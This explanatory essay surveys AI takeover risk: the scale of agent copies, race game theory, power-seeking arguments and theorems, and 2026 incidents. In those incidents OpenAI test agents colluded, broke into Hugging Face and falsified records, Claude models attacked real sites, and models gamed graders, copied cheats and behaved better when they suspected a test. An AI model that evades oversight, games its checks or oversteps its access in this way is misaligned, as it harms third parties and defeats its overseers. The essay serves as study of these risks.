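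But large AI companies own many more chips than one training run needs. A company with a million of the chips in the earlier example could run four million copies. No company employs that many people, and the copies would work day and night. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, though it expects growth to slow. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, four million copies would become 300 million in about three years. At 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of new computing capacity, that would take almost five years.

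These would be 300 million copies of today's agents, which are still worse than skilled people at much of the work those people do. But if human-level AI arrives in the next few years, the hardware to run very many copies of it may already exist or be built soon after.

Karnofsky argues that switching off the servers might not stop the copies, because they could persuade or pay people to rent other servers for them, or appear to work normally while using the company's machines for their own ends. He assumes that the copies would want to work together against people, and leaves the reasons for another essay. Without that assumption, his calculation shows only that they could become numerous. People would also have some advantages, because hundreds of millions of copies need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and copies of the same model share its blind spots.

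### One failure among many developers

The more developers there are, the more likely at least one is to lose control of its system. If each keeps control with probability 0.99, and the outcomes are independent, then 10 developers all keep control with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.90, and 100 developers with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. For 100 developers to all keep control with probability 0.95, each would have to do so with probability about 0.9995.

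Developers also differ in how careful they are. Suppose 99 of them each succeed with probability 0.999, and one, who skips the safety work, succeeds with probability 0.5. The probability that all 100 succeed is about 0.45, even though the average developer is more careful than before.

Real developers use similar methods and read the same papers, so their risks of failure are not independent. Suppose half of each developer's 1% risk comes from a flaw that they all share. The chance that everyone succeeds then rises from 0.37 to 0.60. But if the shared flaw causes trouble, all hundred systems fail together, and no reliable system is left to help with the emergency.

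One failure need not be a catastrophe if other people's systems can contain it. Sam Altman made this argument when he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, in an interview quoted in Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* on Slate Star Codex. Altman said that good people, who are the majority, can usually restrain bad people, and he expected "many, many AIs" to restrain bad actors with AI in the same way. The open-weight lag supports his case, since defenders would have systems several months more advanced than a stray copy of a public model. If they stopped nine stray systems out of ten, the chance of avoiding harm from any of a hundred developers would rise from 0.37 to 0.90.

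A stronger system does not always protect people from a weaker one, though. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, on Firefox. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before the fixes reach users. The model studied these fixes and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. The developers already knew about the flaws, so a stronger system would have helped them only if it got the fixes to users sooner.

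Other defenders are also struggling to keep up. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of serious security flaws that came to light in October, which some people call "Black October". He thinks the strain on emergency responders may show that the system is working, since more people and money are going into repairs. But he expects the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off.

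Containment also requires the defenders' own systems to be on people's side. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among companies is no help if their AI systems cooperate with one another and share goals that conflict with people's. Altman's answer therefore works better against an occasional failure than against a flaw that all the leading systems share.

### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explored the danger of destructive technology that is easy to make. Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could release nuclear energy by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Even if almost everyone had been sensible, some people would have used it out of hatred or madness, or for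 blackmail, and cities would have burned. He concludes that if such an invention is possible, civilisation will probably be devastated once somebody makes it, unless governments have become extremely good at preventing individuals from using it.

In 2015 Alexander had told a similar story on Slate Star Codex that is closer to the worry about AI. Physicists who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb discover a bomb that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T engine, and they post the instructions to every household. If the builder makes a mistake, the bomb destroys half the world, so one careless person could cause the disaster without malice. Alexander thought that publishing AI research would likewise let the most careless developer set the pace.

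The comparison between human-level AI and a bomb made in a kitchen fails in three ways. The bomb needs only household materials, while a model like Fable needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. AI can also find and repair the flaws that another AI would exploit, whereas a bomb can't stop another bomb. Finally, a model that would have been dangerous in June may face much better defences in December, but a bomb does the same damage whenever somebody builds it.

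In other respects AI is worse than nuclear bombs. Many more people will try to build it, because almost every company wants a machine that does skilled work cheaply, while hardly anyone wants to set off a nuclear bomb. A downloaded model is also ready to use, whereas someone with instructions for a bomb still has to build it. Bostrom's story describes today's AI poorly, but it will fit better if costs keep falling and defences don't keep pace.

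### Whether to start when a rival may

Even developers who understand the danger may feel they have to go ahead because others will. At the FAR.AI event, some people described self-improvement as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither had. Conitzer tested this with a game in which two players each decide whether to start a self-improving system. Starting brings that player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage r to each player. He first assumes that if both start, the damage adds up to 2r. In each cell, the first number is A's result.

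| | B starts | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| **A refrains** | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

Starting changes a player's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other player does, so both A and B start if r is below 1. Each then gets 1 − 2r, which is a loss if r is above one half. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when r is between one half and 1. For example, if r is 0.75, both start and lose 0.5 each. If r is 0.25, both start and gain 0.5 each. If r is 1.5, starting hurts the player who does it, so neither has a reason to start.

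Now suppose that self-improving systems either always end in disaster or never do, and nobody knows which. A second system then adds no risk, so the damage is r whether one player starts or both do. If r is below 1, both gain by starting. If r is above 1, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best to start if the other starts and refrain otherwise. Neither case is a prisoner's dilemma.

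Conitzer compares AI companies to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived alone. But if one lights them anyway, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark, because any fire would burn the whole house. He thinks the neighbours might end up in this situation out of habit, if they had always lit small candles and then only very large ones were on sale. AI companies, similarly, are used to everyone pushing ahead.

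Conitzer expects the truth to lie between the two versions. If a second system adds half as much damage as the first, the game is, by the same reasoning, a prisoner's dilemma when r is between two thirds and 1, and a stag hunt when r is between 1 and 2.

| Damage r | Second system adds full damage | Adds half | Adds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both start and gain | Both start and gain | Both start and gain |
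| 0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Both start and gain |
| 1.5 | Both refrain | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |

The distinction affects what it takes to keep an agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side wants to cheat even if it trusts the other, so somebody has to punish cheating. In a stag hunt, each side only needs good evidence that the other is refraining. People who think the damage would far outweigh the benefit should therefore find an agreement easier to keep than the usual talk of a race suggests.

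If human-level AI is easy to build, that evidence is harder to get. Suppose a hundred developers could start, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding that r is below 1. The chance that at least one of them starts is then about 63%. Once one has started, the others have a reason to follow if further systems add little risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to discuss what such evidence could look like. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Each laboratory would stay within a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the exchange of data and wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but he thinks loss is a poor basis for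 a limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives one of his examples, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. A company could therefore obey a limit on loss and still build a far more capable system through later training. Kaplan would rather measure finished models' abilities, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up research, with outside auditors checking the results.

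Faisal also reports that in late November Anthropic delayed training its next large model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement. A leading company loses little from a short delay, so this is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a competitor were about to overtake it.

Auditors can inspect only the developers they know about. backslashN calls the 10^26 figure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, and another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier than planners assumed. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He estimates that a model as good as the first Fable would take about 10^26 operations even with this year's better methods. That meant 32,000 chips for three months in the earlier example, which would be hard to hide. If efficiency keeps rising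 sixfold a year, about 900 chips would be enough in two years.

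## Why AI systems might compete with people for resources

Widespread human-level AI would be much less alarming if the systems had no use for anything people need. There are two main arguments that they would compete with people. One is that agents would seek resources because resources help with almost any goal. The other is that systems that gain resources would spread, whether or not they sought to.

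### From playing chess to robbing banks

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicted that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. His usual example is a chess robot, which would play better with more computing power and with money for chess books and tutors. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) points out that a robot whose only goal is chess therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to act quickly, because whoever takes a resource first can use it for longer and keep it from others. And it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't play chess while it is off.

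Omohundro doubted that designers could simply forbid such behaviour. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagines a machine that feels nauseous whenever it thinks about changing its own code. It might get round this by building a second machine to do the work.

Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into a general thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. The full argument that AI would take what people need has four steps.

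1. An agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal.
2. Survival and resources would help with most of those goals.
3. Capable agents will therefore probably pursue survival and resources.
4. They will pursue them far enough to disempower people.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that each of the last two steps needs much more support than it usually gets. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He hopes to be paid every month but doesn't want to rule the world. An AI system might likewise value resources without thinking them worth a catastrophe.

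Pursuing something useful also has drawbacks. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that a billion dollars might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to make it, since he values the time more and would probably fail. Some people reply that the drawbacks of acquiring resources would be much smaller for a superintelligent system. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes we know what the system wants. He is only partly right, because a more capable agent is less likely to fail, whatever it wants.

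### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied agents that move between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a score, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible total score.

Suppose an agent can choose to be switched off, or stay on and settle in one of three rooms, and these four states have the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Being switched off has the top score in six of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18, a patient agent does best to stay on. With 99 rooms, staying on would be best in 99% of the orders.

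The general proof works by swapping scores. If a reward function makes shutdown the best state, swapping the scores of shutdown and one of the rooms makes that room the best. So at least as many reorderings favour staying on as favour shutdown. The same reasoning works for any two actions that have the symmetry the theorems require, which is that the options left after one action include a relabelled copy of those left after the other.

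Turner and colleagues define power as the average score an agent could achieve across many reward functions, not counting the score from its current state. If each state's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a patient agent stuck in one state can expect 0.5. An agent that can settle in either of two states can expect 0.67, and one with nine to choose from can expect 0.9.

The video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player, illustrates the result. If the rules stay the same but the scoring is chosen arbitrarily, most choices still favour avoiding the ghosts, because a live player can reach thousands of outcomes and a dead player can reach only one.

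The theorems describe optimal policies in finite settings that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues point out that even programs better than any person are rarely optimal in complex settings. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, but they only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. They also count every reordering of the scores equally, although designers usually try to choose good ones.

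The argument about optimal policies is harder to apply to trained systems. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, extends the theory to learned policies. But as *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, Turner has also argued that trained systems do not optimise reward. Training strengthens behaviour that earns reward, but the system may have habits or aims that have little to do with reward. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a loss.

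### What survives the objections

Thorstad shows how much the counting depends on how someone describes the choices. Suppose that instead of being switched off, the agent enters a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where it only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and there are still three rooms, the top score falls in Dreamland in 75% of the possible orders. The theorem now implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland.

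If real agents behaved like this, designers could easily retire them. If real agents would instead treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states is little help in predicting whether they would resist shutdown. This is a strong objection to the theorems as predictions, but a weaker one to Omohundro's example. The chess robot avoids both Dreamland and being switched off because it couldn't play chess in either case.

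How an agent gets its goals also matters. Thorstad values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if these values were swapped, but his upbringing made that very unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more possible rankings that put a crime first, without making him much more likely to commit one. Training could similarly make dangerous goals rare in AI systems, however many such goals are possible.

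As evidence that language models understand such limits, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cancer cure quickly. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and still act differently during a long task.

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are random. He assigns a separate random value to each way the world might turn out, and asks whether rationality alone would lead the agent to seek resources or survival. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. Over a series of choices, he finds that it tends to leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and keep more choices open. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the tendency to keep desires, arguing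 that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

To see why the agent keeps choices open, suppose it can take one of five prizes, which it sees on five successive days. The chance that it likes the first prize best is one in five, so it has an 80% chance of waiting. But an agent can also risk its survival to keep choices open. Gallow imagines an agent that can end the game safely or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time it survives. If its desires are random, it will often prefer to play, because playing leads to more choices. Seeking power also opens up more choices, but it leaves more to chance, and Gallow thinks it is hard to say which tendency would be stronger.

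Gallow's model weakens the claim that people should expect power-seeking even if they know nothing about an AI system's goals. But the model assigns unrelated values to two worlds that differ by a single paperclip, and few real goals work that way. An agent that wants more profit or more discoveries has a steady use for resources.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea. He says an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for those outcomes. If one position improves on another in every direction, almost any agent that maximises its expected results will prefer the better position and accept at least a small risk to reach it.

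Real choices are rarely that simple. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving about 8% for each of the rest. An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and likes all the others prefers the first position, while an agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second. Neither position gives more power for every purpose, so nobody can predict the agent's choice without knowing its goals.

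The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find this attractive unless they already expected to do very well without it, or getting it meant giving up a great deal. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts little about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope to come close to absolute power, but much more about an agent with a good chance of getting it. Runaway self-improvement would therefore make competition more likely, and would also make people less able to win.

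One person can have power without others having less of it. In Tarsney's example, each member of a group ordering pizza will accept any toppings another member suggests, so everyone has absolute power over the pizza. But if they want different toppings and none of them will compromise, one person can gain power only if another loses some.

### Selection without intent

AI systems could also compete with people without seeking power. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks points out that evolution needs only variation, a way to pass on traits, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems differ, developers base new versions on old ones, and companies run more copies of whatever works best. Hendrycks expects commercial and military competition to favour systems that gain influence and put their own spread ahead of people's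 interests.

Suppose 1% of the AI agents in a market earn more than the rest, so their owners increase their number by 20% a month, while the number of other agents grows by 10% a month. The faster-growing group will make up half the market in less than four and a half years. This could happen even if no agent had the goal of spreading and no developer planned it. If these agents earn more because they are better at getting computers, contracts and favourable laws, the market will fill with agents that are good at getting those things.

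The selection argument avoids most of Gallow's and Thorstad's objections because it doesn't rely on a theory of what machines want, but it depends on who controls the copying. People bred friendly dogs from wolves by choosing which animals had puppies, and customers can influence AI in a similar way by choosing obedient agents. Hendrycks worries that competition will force companies to hand those choices over to AI, or to accept agents that only appear obedient. The argument is therefore weak while buyers can tell good behaviour from an imitation of it and can insist on good behaviour despite competition, but it gets stronger as either condition fails.

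### When a small population can survive beside a large one

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) applies a principle from ecology to people and machines. According to the principle of competitive exclusion, a species with even a slight advantage over another will dominate in the long run. But two species can live side by side if they use sufficiently different resources. Ecologists describe this with a pair of equations:

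dH/dt = r_H H (1 − (H + aM)/K_H)

dM/dt = r_M M (1 − (M + bH)/K_M)

Here H is the number of people and M the number of machines. The two r's are the rates at which they multiply when resources are plentiful. K_H and K_M are the carrying capacities, the largest populations the available resources could support if the other group were absent. The number a is the ratio of how much of people's resources one machine takes to how much one person takes, and b is the ratio of how much of the machines' resources one person takes to how much one machine takes.

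Suppose that K_H is 10 billion and K_M is 100 times as large, or one trillion. Each machine takes a fraction *a* of the resources that one person uses. If *a* is 1%, a trillion machines take as much as 10 billion people would, which leaves nothing for people. People therefore survive only if *a* is below 1%. The table assumes that people take nothing from the machines.

| What one machine takes, compared with one person (a) | People who can live beside a trillion machines |
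|---|---|
| 0% | 10 billion |
| 0.1% | 9 billion |
| 0.5% | 5 billion |
| 1% or more | None |

An ecological niche is roughly the set of resources and conditions a species lives on. In this model, people keep their niche if machines use only a very small share of it. For example, a machine that draws one kilowatt needs about 30 square metres of solar panels. On farmland, the panels would take up about 1.5% of the cropland that feeds one person, which is above the model's limit, but in a desert they would take up almost no cropland.

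A job differs from other niches because it gives the machines or their owners a reason to provide for people. The model leaves this out, along with law, ownership and design. People might own farmland that no machine could legally use, and governments might limit the number of machines. The equations therefore illustrate how a much larger population can crowd out a smaller one, even if each member of the larger population takes very little, but they don't forecast that this will happen.

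Companies that run data centres already compete with phone makers for memory chips and with households for electricity. These contests are between people, and people decide how the chips are used. The contests show that AI can use up things people want even when it does exactly as it is told, so *a* is already above zero, but they are not evidence that AI systems seek chips or power for themselves. People can still settle these contests by building more chip factories and power stations, changing electricity prices, or refusing permission for a data centre. That would be harder if AI systems kept their own earnings and spent them on more chips.

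### Space, trade and modest aims

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber expects advanced AI to move into space, where most of the resources are. Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. Machines that collected the rest would have little to gain by taking Earth's share too.

Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that giving up even a small amount of energy would still be a loss to the machines. Leaving Earth its sunlight would mean giving up about 14 thousandths of a second of the Sun's output each year. The same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, one of the world's richest men, would be about $77, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who asks. If the machines had a use for the energy and didn't care about people at all, they would take it.

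But Arnault doesn't rob strangers of $77 either, because of the law and presumably his conscience. Very slight concern for people, or respect for their property, would be enough for machines to leave them the sunlight. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies only to machines that have neither. A more immediate problem with relying on space is that the machines would start on Earth. They would build their first mines, factories and power stations here, so competition could be fiercest before they could leave.

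Trade is another alternative to conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay cites J. Storrs Hall's point that an AI trying to become a superpower on its own would have to outpace the whole world economy. It would do much better to specialise and sell its services. Trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at making everything, a result economists call comparative advantage.

Both sides also have a reason to bargain if fighting would harm them both. Suppose people and an AI system dispute resources worth 100. The system would win a fight with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting itself, whoever won. On average, a fight would leave the system with 50 (0.6 × 100 − 10) and people with 30 (0.4 × 100 − 10). Both would prefer any deal that gives the system between 50 and 70 and people the rest.

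But suppose the system will improve itself over the next year until it would win a fight with probability 0.9. A fight would then be worth 80 to it, so it would accept no less, and people would get at most 20. People would do better to fight now, which is worth 30 to them, unless the system can make a credible promise not to demand more later.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose making such promises credible through law. AI systems would have the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AI systems could then both gain from many small trades, and a side that attacked would lose all future ones. This could work well while the two sides are fairly evenly matched, but it is less reassuring if one becomes so strong that no court can enforce a judgment against it. Property rights would also let AI systems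 legally build up the resources that make them strong.

Finally, some systems may have no reason to compete. Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so hoarding resources would just delay the delivery. Suppose an agent with a limited task like this has a 99.9% chance of completing it by ordinary means. If a successful bid for power would make completion certain, and a failed one would make it impossible, the bid is worth making only if it is more than 99.9% likely to succeed. But an agent that could do a million times better with power than without it would make the same bid even if its chance of success were only two in a million.

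Modest aims are therefore a good protection against any system that isn't almost certain to win. Developers can give their systems such aims, but a company that wants to maximize profit has a reason to ask its agents to do the same.

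## How AI agents have acted when rules stood in their way

An agent with a limited task has little reason to grab resources if it can almost certainly succeed by ordinary means. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents limited tasks, many of them impossible, and about 700 of the agents attacked another company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The tasks came from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to attack a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to see what the models could do, so it left out many of the safeguards it puts on its products, but it tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

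Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers July 7 to 13. During that period, about 1,200 agents found a way to contact one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they could produce the right flag for any task without solving it.

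That would have been enough to pass. But the agents had read about ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check. The agents spent days trying to get past the check they expected, and they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly to look for clues about it. They ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data. Between July 13 and 19, agents also took control of a research cluster at OpenAI.

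METR had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Login details or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these labels in detail. If they are roughly right, the 66 are a small example of instrumental convergence, because those agents sought access that might be useful for almost any goal. Their goal was only to pass a test, which they had no chance of doing by ordinary means.

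However, some agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This fits the theory better than it may seem to, because an agent that values continuing to run only as a means to passing loses little by stopping once it thinks it has failed.

Many agents recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access. But when METR searched about 1,300 transcripts, it found at most six agents that had considered alerting a person, and none that had done so.

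The transcripts are imperfect evidence. In about 7% of them, agents falsified part of the record of their own actions. The cases METR found were all small, obvious tests of a trick meant for the scorer, and the agents rarely seemed interested in deceiving people. But METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR says it can't rule out that Sol misled it.

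### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27. Staff traced the alarm to agents using a message board but let the evaluation continue. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the tests. By July 8, the agents had a new board.

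Hugging Face stopped the attack by cutting the agents off on July 13, a week before their developer, OpenAI, knew about it. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. An alarm on July 19 led OpenAI to the agents, and OpenAI connected them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

OpenAI had programs that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it hadn't switched them on for these tests. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. These are the company's own estimates, made after it knew what had gone wrong, but they suggest that people had better tools than the ones they used.

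People regained control within days and with bearable losses, so the incident was not a loss of control. OpenAI locked away the model behind most of the attack and paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

### Real websites

Anthropic had its own cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes tests in which Claude believed it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. People had set the boundary incorrectly, and a model that believes a website is part of an exercise has no reason to avoid attacking it.

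The Next Web also reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and that an internal research model attacked other organisations' systems. The models ran without the security safeguards of released products because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. The same outside partner built the tests in every case. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

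Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed recent tests in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. It found no model that had broken out to reach outside systems, though some had exploited mistakes in the set-up.

### Cheating alone and in company

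These incidents are rare among an enormous number of runs, so controlled tests give a better idea of how often agents break rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in a set of British government security tests took banned shortcuts. When testers asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models admitted less than half the time that taking them was wrong. AISI, which ran the tests, did not prompt any model to cheat, and it treats its figures as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed cases.

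An agent's behaviour can change completely when it sees what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

In the main experiments, which used one OpenAI model, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could look at a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated, compared with 94% when it contained a cheat that the automatic check had accepted.

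The size of the effect varied between OpenAI's models. In another experiment, Vaid put different numbers of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna, the model in the main experiments, may not need an example to cheat. It cheated fairly often here without one. When Vaid told agents working alone only that code passing the tests would be accepted, 44% of them cheated.

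Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw the rejected cheats in the record cheated anyway. The record still showed them a method that worked. Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came before the cheat was accepted. When the record showed one agent's cheat and no verdict on it, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 when there was one warning and 2 when there were two. Once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

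These results help explain why over 90% of the agents already on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. They also mean that a developer who tests one agent and finds that it cheats 4% of the time can't assume that a thousand of them will cheat independently. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and most of the effect disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes from one that had seen a cheat. Vaid studied only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most experiments.

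### Working for the grader

The agents at OpenAI focused heavily on how the scorer worked. Training may encourage this, because it rewards whatever scores well. A model that does what its developers want behaves identically to one that does whatever gets a good grade, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, researchers have to test them in situations where the grader rewards something else.

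In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and trained copies of each on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other set, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

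| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would score well. The left-hand column shows that this improvement depended on what the model believed about the grader. A tester who saw only the right-hand column would miss this and conclude that training had improved the model's character.

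A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. The gap also widened for trivial preferences, such as which quotation marks to use in code, though less clearly on some tasks. These results show that ordinary training can lead a model to seek approval without anyone intending it. But they come from a single training run without safety training, and mostly from short tasks, so they don't show how strongly released models seek approval.

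A system that tries to satisfy its grader does not necessarily seek power. It may even be easy to control while the grader watches it and judges well. The danger comes when nobody is grading, when the grader makes mistakes, or when the system can tamper with the grading, as the agents in July tried to do.

### When models suspect a test

Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training because stating the grader's preference outright often revealed that the models were being tested. When told the preference directly, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users wanted.

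In another case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how common such reasoning is.

Testers can't rely on a model's written output to show whether it suspects a test. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic about the training of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of the episodes that Anthropic sampled, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the task nor the model's output mentioned grading.

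A model that suspects it is being tested could look much safer than it is. Suppose it suspects a test in 95% of runs and always behaves well in those, but breaks the rules in 60% of the others. Testers would see it break the rules in only 3% of all runs. This makes good results hard to interpret. Vaid thinks alignment training may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, but a model that recognised the set-up as a test of honesty might have behaved the same way.

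Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better, though. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test, which is why they focused so much on the scorer. Claude attacked a real website while it believed it was in a simulation. A model that thinks nothing is real may be careful because it thinks somebody is watching, but it may also be careless because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

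### Two readings of the record

People who expect to lose control can point out that more capable agents did more serious damage, and that their developers found out late. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because more capable models can cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect. If breaches became a tenth as common but each did twenty times as much harm, total harm would double. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, calls the July attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one people get.

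Supporters of this reading have to explain why Opus 5.5 resisted the example that most of Vaid's agents followed. If growing ability inevitably led to breaches, such an advanced model should not have behaved so well. They must also explain why ordinary product safeguards seem to have such a large effect. They can reply that training and safeguards work only while people can catch and recognise bad behaviour, and that models may do well on tests partly because they have learned what testers look for. The ranking of models may also depend on the set-up. In a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

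Those who expect people to stay in charge can say that people found each of these problems, stopped the agents and strengthened the safeguards. No system in these incidents is known to have sought lasting power. The agents in July were trying to get a passing score, and their attack did not improve their score.

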